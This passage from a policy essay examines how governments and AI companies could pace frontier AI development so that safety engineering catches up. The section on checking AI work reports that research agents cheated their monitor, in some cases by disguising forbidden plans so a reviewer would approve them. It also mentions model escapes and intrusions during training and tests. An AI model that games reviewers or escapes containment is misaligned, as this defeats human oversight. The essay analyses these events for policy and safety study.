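| 50% | 4.6 doublings | 12 doublings |
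| 80% | 9 doublings | 23 doublings |

If AI can speed up equal shares of safety and capability work, the safety project finishes earlier, but capability grows just as much in the meantime. The safety project catches up with capability only if AI can speed up a larger share of the safety work.

Nobody has measured these shares. Capability research also has slow steps, including training runs that last weeks or months. Its experiments need scarce compute, and it requires judgment of the kind that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked. But many capability tests have automatic scores, and companies ordered much of the hardware for the next models years ago. Few companies, by contrast, have begun building sites that would meet the highest security level.

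Monitoring software, sandbox repairs and better training environments could keep pace with frontier models because most of the work is programming, and developers can often test the results quickly. Secure buildings and verification chips will probably fall further behind unless companies start work on them early.

### Who checks the AI's work?

Using AI for safety work raises a problem of trust, because the systems doing the work are the kind that developers are trying to make safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automating alignment research is dangerous even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Many parts of the research have no clear test of success, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe and see no reason to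 stop.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A few disguised forbidden plans so that the reviewer would approve them. None of the methods the study reports as its best came from confirmed cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor was also a copy of the model it was checking, so the two may overlook the same mistakes.

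Human checks can use up much of the time that automation saves. In the 36-month example, AI reduces 28.8 months of work to 2.9. If people need a quarter of the original time to check that work, checking adds 7.2 months, and the whole project takes 17 months instead of 10. A faster model would barely help, because checking takes more than twice as long as the automated work.

Developers could sample the work instead of checking everything. A random sample of 50 attempts from Chen and colleagues' experiment would have had about a 70 percent chance of including at least one cheat. This would be a good way to discover that agents cheat, but would miss nearly all individual cases. Sampling is enough if individual mistakes are harmless, but a single hidden flaw can defeat a sandbox.

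Competition may also tempt developers to check less. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up its output partly by letting more code through without human review. A frontier developer that did the same with safeguards could meet its deadline without knowing whether they worked.

### When checking is easier than doing the work

Many results take much less effort to check than to produce. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-written mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every logical step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem is stated as intended, but does not have to trust the system that found the proof. Engineers can check a security patch by repeating the attack it should stop and then running the program's usual tests. Anthropic's thousands of security repairs are partly this kind of work.

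Code can pass such checks and still have flaws. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and a patch can stop one attack while creating another flaw. Sumner gives three examples of code that compiled and looked plausible but contained serious bugs, which separate copies of Claude caught in review. AI reviewers can therefore find real mistakes, at least when they have specific code to examine.

The evidence is weaker for open-ended research. AI reviewers found many of the same faults in the agents' two papers as the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have criticised any paper.

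Containment is hard to check because engineers must show that no way out exists. Even after a thousand failed escape attempts, a stronger model might succeed. Simpler safeguards make checking easier. For example, a slow physical connection may take longer to install than a software filter, but engineers can measure how much data it carries without trusting the AI that helped design it or understanding every decision the AI made.

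## What could governments pace, and which delays would that address?

Governments could delay the release of new models, or slow their training and their use inside the companies that build them. Rules on release would give testers more time, but they would not have covered the escapes of summer 2026, which happened during training and testing. Several proposals would cover those stages. Most would add only weeks or months, but highly secure data centres and verifiable chips take years to build.

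### Release or development?

An October 2026 article in Observer argues for pacing only deployment. Under its proposal, companies could invest and train as fast as they like, but could not release a finished model until independent evaluators or a regulator had checked it. The article compares this to the pharmaceutical industry, where laboratories create dangerous compounds but nobody can sell one until it has passed safety tests. China already requires security assessments for certain generative AI services, although its regulators put more weight on content and social stability than on loss of control.

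Delaying releases suits risks that begin with customers. Customers cannot misuse a product before it goes on sale, and software companies can use the delay to fix flaws. A delay may also slow developers who learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supposes that Chinese companies gain about six months of progress from following American ones. If American companies held back their models for six months, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new models to learn from. But ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies.

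The summer's incidents are the main evidence against relying on release rules. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests, so a regulator that could only block releases could not have stopped them. Longer testing might even increase the danger, because tests of a model's full abilities run with fewer safeguards. A company could also use an unreleased model to build its successor, while the public and most outside testers knew only the older one.

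Drug regulation goes further than the Observer article. An American company has to clear its plans with the regulator before it first gives an experimental drug to people, usually years before it can sell the drug. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a company gives a new model tools and network access, or uses it in its own research.

Governments could also slow development while leaving deployment alone. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today.

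### What the main proposals ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

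The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded within about a week with *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper aims to minimise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It argues that the government could order companies to slow down now, with almost no preparation. The government could begin with a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, and then replace it with more precise rules.

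Researchers at the think tank IFP are more hesitant. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, especially if governments do it badly. They want any intervention to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
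- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous.
- It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would first specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They say this plan will be impossible without preparation. The AI Futures Project seems to disagree, but it has a complete pause in mind. A pause is simple to order, whereas thresholds require a government that can tell when a company has crossed one.

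Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds a political reason to prepare, which is that alarmed politicians without a good plan may choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two. Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation, since someone could oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress to give institutions and cyberdefenders time to react.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. The second step needs government help because companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei wants an antitrust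 waiver. According to the article, the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei wants this now but did not in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. Today's models do show such problems. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

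His November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
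3. Outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build its successors.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

OpenAI published a different proposal within hours. According to Diario TI, it relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives government no specific role.

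### Approval and capability thresholds

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that models be approved before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A qualified tester would examine every model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release if the risk was unacceptable.

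Requiring approval for a release helps testers who need more time only if an inconclusive result also blocks approval. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If the law had treated that result as a failure, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to give the testers more time, access and compute. A law that required testing but not a clear result would still have allowed the release.

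Capability thresholds can apply earlier, to training and internal use. A government agency would name a dangerous ability and the safeguards required for models that have it. Amodei's essay gives no concrete values. Unlike a fixed delay, a threshold makes a company wait only until the safeguard is ready. Suppose a law required SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, for models that can fully automate AI research. If such models became possible at the start of 2028, a company would have to wait six months to two and a half years, the expected lag for SL5. A company that started building SL5 security before its competitors would wait less, so the rule would also reward early work on slow projects.

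Thresholds depend on measurement, which failed at the frontier for about half of 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving governments the power to block models, but expects contested judgement calls and prefers limits on research compute for now. Lifland and colleagues had described a ceiling on total risk as their best guess at an ideal system, once governments are ready for it. Their example was less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below this ceiling for a year would still create a risk of about

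1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

Assessors would also have to distinguish a risk of 1 percent a month from a risk of 2 percent. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely, which suggests that nobody can yet measure risk that precisely.

### Limits on compute

A compute cap limits the compute used to improve AI but leaves companies free to serve customers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines three rules. A hard cap on a company's total research compute is meant for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misalignment. Below the cap, a progressive tax addresses harms that grow gradually and society needs time to adapt to. A separate limit on individual training runs makes evasion harder.

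How much a cap would slow AI depends on whether better software can make up for it. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), researchers need compute for experiments to discover better algorithms, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. A four-month doubling time would become eight months. If software instead accounts for 46 percent of the growth and continues unaffected, as an earlier estimate assumed, the result is

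4 ÷ (0.46 + 0.54 ÷ 2) ≈ 5.5 months

Over a three-year project, the time horizon would double 4.5 times in the first case and 6.6 times in the second. Neither case accounts for AI systems that greatly speed up software research without more chips. Such systems would weaken the cap further.

Lifland and colleagues propose controlling how companies divide their compute rather than the total amount. In their example, companies would use at least 70 percent for serving customers and at least 25 percent for safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Safety research would have five times as much compute as in the reference case in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, and capability research would have a tenth as much.

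A company could evade this limit by calling capability research "safety". Lifland and colleagues would therefore require it to publish, with few exceptions, all code and results from the safety share. Competitors could then copy any capability advance, so the company would gain less from cheating, and outsiders could spot serious violations. Leicht agrees that limits on inputs are easy to measure but considers them fairly easy to game.

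The 25 percent would help where safety work needs computation, such as repeated tests and monitoring. To get shielded buildings, vetted staff or new chip designs, a company would have to move money and people rather than chips, and construction would still take time.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators don't delay anything by themselves, but they could gather information that other pacing rules depend on. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026), six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. People in such a position could check how much compute a company devotes to research, which model it uses for that work, and whether the safeguards it promised exist.

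Within one country, inspectors with good access could check much of what verification chips are meant to check. Agreements between rival countries are harder to verify. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei offers the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI. It objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering routine questions. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because monitoring power use and network traffic can give clues.

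### Which delays would each instrument relieve?

| Instrument | Testing | Security and containment | Verification hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Yes, if an inconclusive test blocks the release | No, because the model already exists inside the company | No |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, if someone can measure the ability | Yes, even for slow projects, if the law requires them | No, unless the law requires it |
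| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Yes, for existing tests | Only repairs that take weeks | No |
| Compute cap | Yes | Yes, if it lasts for years | Yes, if it lasts for years |
| Shifting resources to safety | Yes, where compute or staff are short | Partly, but construction still takes time | Partly, if the money goes there |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, where access is the obstacle | They can find faults but don't repair them | No, but they may replace some of it within a country |

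A long compute cap could give engineers time to develop verification chips, but rivals might not agree to such a cap until they could verify it. Governments can avoid this problem by funding the hardware before any agreement, as IFP recommends, or by starting with domestic limits that auditors can check.

### How much would a waiting period slow progress?

Under Amodei's proposal, a company could still use its new model for safety work during the wait. He calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. In a nuclear reactor, control rods absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction under control.

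Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months (about 122 days), each generation doubles the time horizon, and all progress stops during the wait. The last column of the table is for a safeguard that takes three years to build and is needed after five doublings.

| Waiting period | Time between generations | Increase | Doublings in three years | How late the safeguard is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
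| None | 122 days | – | 9 | 16 months |
| 14 days | 136 days | 12% | 8.1 | 14 months |
| 60 days | 182 days | 49% | 6.0 | 6 months |
| 90 days | 212 days | 74% | 5.2 | 1 month |

On these assumptions, a 90-day wait would nearly remove the lag. The real effect would be much smaller, because progress would not stop. Researchers would keep working, experiments and training runs would continue, and older models would still help. If research runs at a fraction r of its full speed during a wait of w days, the progress lost is

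delay = w × (1 − r)

METR's findings at Anthropic imply that progress there is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. If the newest model provides this speedup and its predecessor would provide a factor of 1.5, the company works at 1.5 ÷ 1.7, or 88 percent, of full speed while it waits to use the newest model. It would lose about 7 days of progress in a 60-day wait, about 11 days in a 90-day wait and less than 2 days in a 14-day wait. Even if the company used no AI for 60 days, it would lose only about 25 days of progress.

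The effect grows as AI does more of the research, because a company then loses more by working with an older model. Lifland models the rule as beginning in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, which he considers a generous assumption. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are total delays over the whole period, not per generation, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

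The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as "significantly greater" capability. It could also use what it learns from permitted safety work to build a more capable model. Lifland and colleagues suggested a stricter version in August that would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If time horizons double every four months, those models would have about a fifth of the newest models' time horizon.

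A wait can help testers even if it hardly slows capability progress. METR's standard tests take one to two weeks, so most would fit into the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this period. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not 60. A three-year construction project would gain almost nothing from any of these waits unless the waits slowed many generations of models in a row.

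### What is in force or pending in December 2026?

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

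Two bills in Congress cover AI models before their release. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to explain publicly how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require reports on some internal models, including those shown to be capable of greatly speeding up AI research. As Fist and colleagues describe them, both bills would give the government information about development but would not slow it unless someone acted on that information. The chip bills headed for the annual defence act concern exports, not the pace of development at American companies.

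Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that their bill would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and any bill the present one has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold the majority, which may improve the chances of AI legislation, but Punto Informatico notes that Trump can veto it.

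States have moved sooner, though mainly on transparency. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Diario TI contrasts this with an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October and would have overridden state laws. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state laws only on the specific points it already covers.

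The European Union has the strongest of these powers over a model on the market. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these duties apply only if a provider places the model on the European market, so the Commission has much less power over a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

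## Would government pacing let engineering catch up?

Pacing lets safety engineering catch up only if it delays dangerous capabilities more than it delays the safety work, and developers use the extra time to do that work. A slowdown of a year or two could meet both conditions. Critics worry mainly that China would overtake the United States, that the government lacks expertise, that the leading companies would write the rules, and that people would wait longer for the benefits of AI.

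### When does a slowdown close the gap?

In the earlier example, safeguards need 24 months and the capability that makes them necessary is 12 months away, so the safeguards arrive 12 months late. If governments halve the pace of AI progress from today, the capability arrives after 24 months and the safeguards are ready on time. But the same rules may also slow the safety work. If they stretch that work to 30 months, the safeguards are still six months late.

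More generally, if a policy makes capability progress take a times as long and safety work b times as long, the earlier formula for the lag becomes

lag = b × lead time − a × warning time

where both times are what they would be without the policy.

| Pace of capability | Capability arrives after | Safeguards take | How late they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
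| Halved | 24 months | 24 months | 0 |
| Halved | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Halved | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |

In the last row, capability takes twice as long and the safety work only one and a half times as long, yet the slowdown does not help the safety work catch up. The safety project was originally twice as long, so the same percentage delay adds twice as many months to it. Badly designed rules therefore harm long projects, such as secure data centres, the most.

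Rules could slow safety work. A compute cap with no exception for safety would leave less compute for repeated tests, and a ban on using new models internally would remove a good tool for finding software flaws. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids the second problem by exempting safety work. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that in Anthropic's own version, the company decides what counts as safety work.

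The start date matters too. If the rules take effect after m months, only the remaining 12 − m months of progress take twice as long, so the capability arrives after

m + 2 × (12 − m) = 24 − m months

Each month spent passing the law reduces the time gained by a month. Six months of negotiation would make the safeguards six months late, even if the law did not slow safety work.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, discusses pacing in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes safety progress (learning to build more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (knowing how dangerous the next step would be) and capability restraint (being able to hold back). Pacing provides only capability restraint. In the example, people still have to finish the safeguards and know that the capability is 12 months away rather than 6 or 36.

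Carlsmith also warns against imagining a single pause that solves the problem. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability and specify how a developer can earn permission to continue. The capability thresholds that Amodei proposes would work similarly.

### What could developers do with the time?

Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could learn so little about alignment from that year's models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

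This is persuasive for alignment research but less so for engineering. Engineers didn't need a deceptive model to begin designing a shielded building or a chip that keeps weights secret. If a company had started work in 2023 on a secure site that takes three years to build, the site could be in use now. That would have required money and an early decision, but not a slowdown.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related argument against slowing down, which is that safety work may be most productive just before developers build a dangerous system, so they should get close to that point quickly and do the work there. That could suit experiments on models, but a company that began a 24-month construction project at that point would have to wait there for 24 months while competitors caught up.

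How long a slowdown needs to be also depends on what the time is for. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment researchers could use a few years well, if the rules leave them enough compute and access to capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead use a pause to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade, so a slowdown long enough to build a secure data centre would be far too short for their plan.

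### Would a slowdown create a hardware overhang?

If companies keep buying chips while they train smaller models, capability could jump when the slowdown ends. Suppose developers freeze the size of their largest training runs for two years while the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. If training then gets the same share as before, the largest runs can grow at once by

2.5² ≈ 6.3 times

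At the usual fivefold annual rate, this jump would add about 14 months of growth in training compute at once. Developers would still be behind the old trend, since training compute would have grown 25-fold without the freeze. But testers would have no intermediate models to learn from. Governments could avoid much of this problem by raising the limit in stages.

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. A reader replied that research is the bottleneck for many technologies, but for AI it might be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The objection is reasonable because computing power accounts for roughly half of the recent growth in time horizons. The historical record is mildly reassuring, but AI could be an exception.

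In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject hardware overhang as a reason to race ahead. They expect intelligence to have thresholds, so moving fast would not guarantee gradual change. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power could discover far more efficient algorithms, and the same chips could then run thousands of smarter systems. Even without such a discovery, the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that building more AI systems sooner would solve alignment, because some of the research has to happen in sequence.

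They add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is a good reason to doubt his sincerity, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

### Would China overtake the United States?

Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the example, American companies that halve their pace reach the dangerous capability after 24 months. A Chinese company that is six months behind and keeps its pace reaches it after 18 months, before the American safeguards are ready. If it is 12 months behind, it reaches the capability at the same time as the American companies. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they might slow down somewhat too, but halving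 the American pace could still use up the whole lead.

Amodei proposes protecting the lead while slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

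The New Indian Express objects that Amodei is asking the country to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it gets fewer chips. This suggests that sharing evidence about incidents could do more than export controls to persuade China to stop. Export controls may still be useful if China doesn't stop, because they affect how fast it can go.

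Carlsmith argues that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent if the rival rushes, but raises it from 10 to 50 percent if the rival holds back. Each side may do best by copying the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. A country that rushes because it assumes its rival will can cause a race that would not otherwise have happened. But Carlsmith concedes that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush anyway.

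Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown won't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

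An agreement would also have to last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to match a leader that has paused. With a hundredth of the compute, it would need about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments, while automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he doubts it could do so for decades. A few years would cover the 24-month project in the example and much of the time developers need to reach SL5.

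Restarting AI development could be harder than stopping it. An international body that approved new models would need to see each country's training methods, which an inspector could pass to a rival. If the countries combined all their AI development into one project to avoid this, whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Carlsmith regards this concentration of power as one of the most serious dangers of international restraint.

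### Does the government have the expertise?

ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion from September, gives $10 million as the funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that tests AI models. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices EquiStamp quoted, a single test with 50 unpublished software flaws could cost the Center half of its funding.

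Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. Rebuilding it takes time, so the agency that would enforce a slowdown couldn't start immediately. If Congress passed a law today but the agency needed six months to hire people who could apply it, the effect on the example would be the same as passing the law six months later.

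Lifland would still rather trust the government than let companies weigh the risks of their own work. Carlsmith is also comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation. A regulator does not need to build AI, just as the Federal Aviation Administration does not need to build aircraft, and it can require developers to prove that their systems are safe. This leaves the regulator with much less work, but it still needs experts who can recognise a bad safety case.

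### Would the leading companies write the rules?

The investor David Sacks argues that regulation may become a barrier to entry, according to El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA*. OpenAI and Google can afford auditors, evaluators and lawyers, but a new company may not be able to. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation.

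The leading companies may also gain from a slowdown. In *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov of Savvi AI tells PYMNTS that training new models costs billions, while most business customers do not use the most advanced ones. Selling existing models for longer would be more profitable. New rules could also burden the cheaper open and Chinese models that compete with the leading companies' models.

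Anthropic's delay shows why outsiders are suspicious. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's own documents record the original training date and the new one. The company told investors about the delay in a filing on 26 October, went public on 19 November, and presented the delay as a safety measure 11 days later. Tech Trenches still believes something was postponed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

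These motives are a reason to check the details of a proposal, but they don't show that a slowdown is unnecessary. Amodei's principles would apply only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would face no new costs until they approached the frontier. Those costs would then be a real barrier, but Congress could lower it by paying for the required tests. Embedded evaluators could also confirm a delay that outsiders cannot see.

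Product liability, an alternative that ChinaTalk discusses in connection with Sacks, makes companies pay for the harm they cause and would need no new agency. Amodei wants to keep it but considers it insufficient without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Liability works best when a company can afford the damage, but the damage from the largest AI disasters could exceed any company's assets.

### What do delayed benefits cost?

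A slowdown could lead to more deaths if better models would have led to new treatments sooner. El Espectador mentions Anthropic's partnership with the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and observes that nobody counts a three-year delay in a medicine's arrival as a harm of regulation. The harm is smaller than it first appears, because people can keep using existing models and most companies have not yet adopted the newest ones.

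Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today. If safe superintelligence could prevent most deaths, each year without it would cost lives. As a first approximation, another year's delay is worthwhile if

fall in AI risk during the year > other risk of death during the year

The initial risk hardly matters in this comparison. Even if superintelligence had a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, waiting would help only if that risk was falling fast enough. Bostrom concludes that people alive today should generally want a delay of a few years at most.

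About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so Carlsmith puts a person's annual risk of dying from causes other than AI at 0.75 percent. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent, which Carlsmith considers too high. If a year's delay lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, it would be worthwhile by Carlsmith's figure but not by Bostrom's. Carlsmith also gives great weight to future generations. He estimates civilisation's risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent a year, which would justify a longer delay.

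All these comparisons assume that superintelligence would almost eliminate the other risks. If it only reduced them, waiting would do less harm. Carlsmith concludes that at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile in a well-coordinated world, but he warns against demanding something close to proof of safety before development resumes.

Engineering complicates the comparison because a half-finished building provides no protection. In the 24-month example, a six-month delay would cost half as much as a 12-month delay but leave the models unprotected when the dangerous capability arrived. Governments should therefore base the length of a slowdown on the time needed to build the safeguards they want, or end it once those safeguards work.

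### Two views that cut across the dispute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that safety already slows the use of AI wherever mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether somebody will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis.

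If hospitals and regulators already wait for reliable systems, safety engineers have more time than the growth of AI capabilities suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But they assume that risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against this assumption because it happened during a test. Their argument is much stronger for medical software than for containment.

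In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) supports pacing as a way to make progress faster, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This works only if a slowdown prevents interruptions that would delay progress more than the slowdown itself does. Halving the pace for a year delays progress by six months, while OpenAI's two stoppages after its containment failures lasted 25 days in total and did not affect all its work. Preventing interruptions on that scale would not justify such a slowdown, but preventing a major accident or a long shutdown ordered by frightened politicians could.

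### Where do the main actors stand in late 2026?

The American government opposes a mandatory slowdown. According to The New Indian Express, President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax" and said "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. But the White House has signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies and, as Amodei notes, set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

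China has not endorsed Amodei's plan either. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The plan's export controls make that interpretation easy to defend.

The heads of several leading companies support pacing in principle. The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* quotes Altman's agreement and Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. But El Espectador reports that two days after Amodei's essay, Musk announced plans for four more versions of his company's Grok model and Altman announced new launches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after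 the essay and two more models in November, before pausing further general releases of frontier models. This is what one would expect if each company would accept a common slowdown but did not want to go first.

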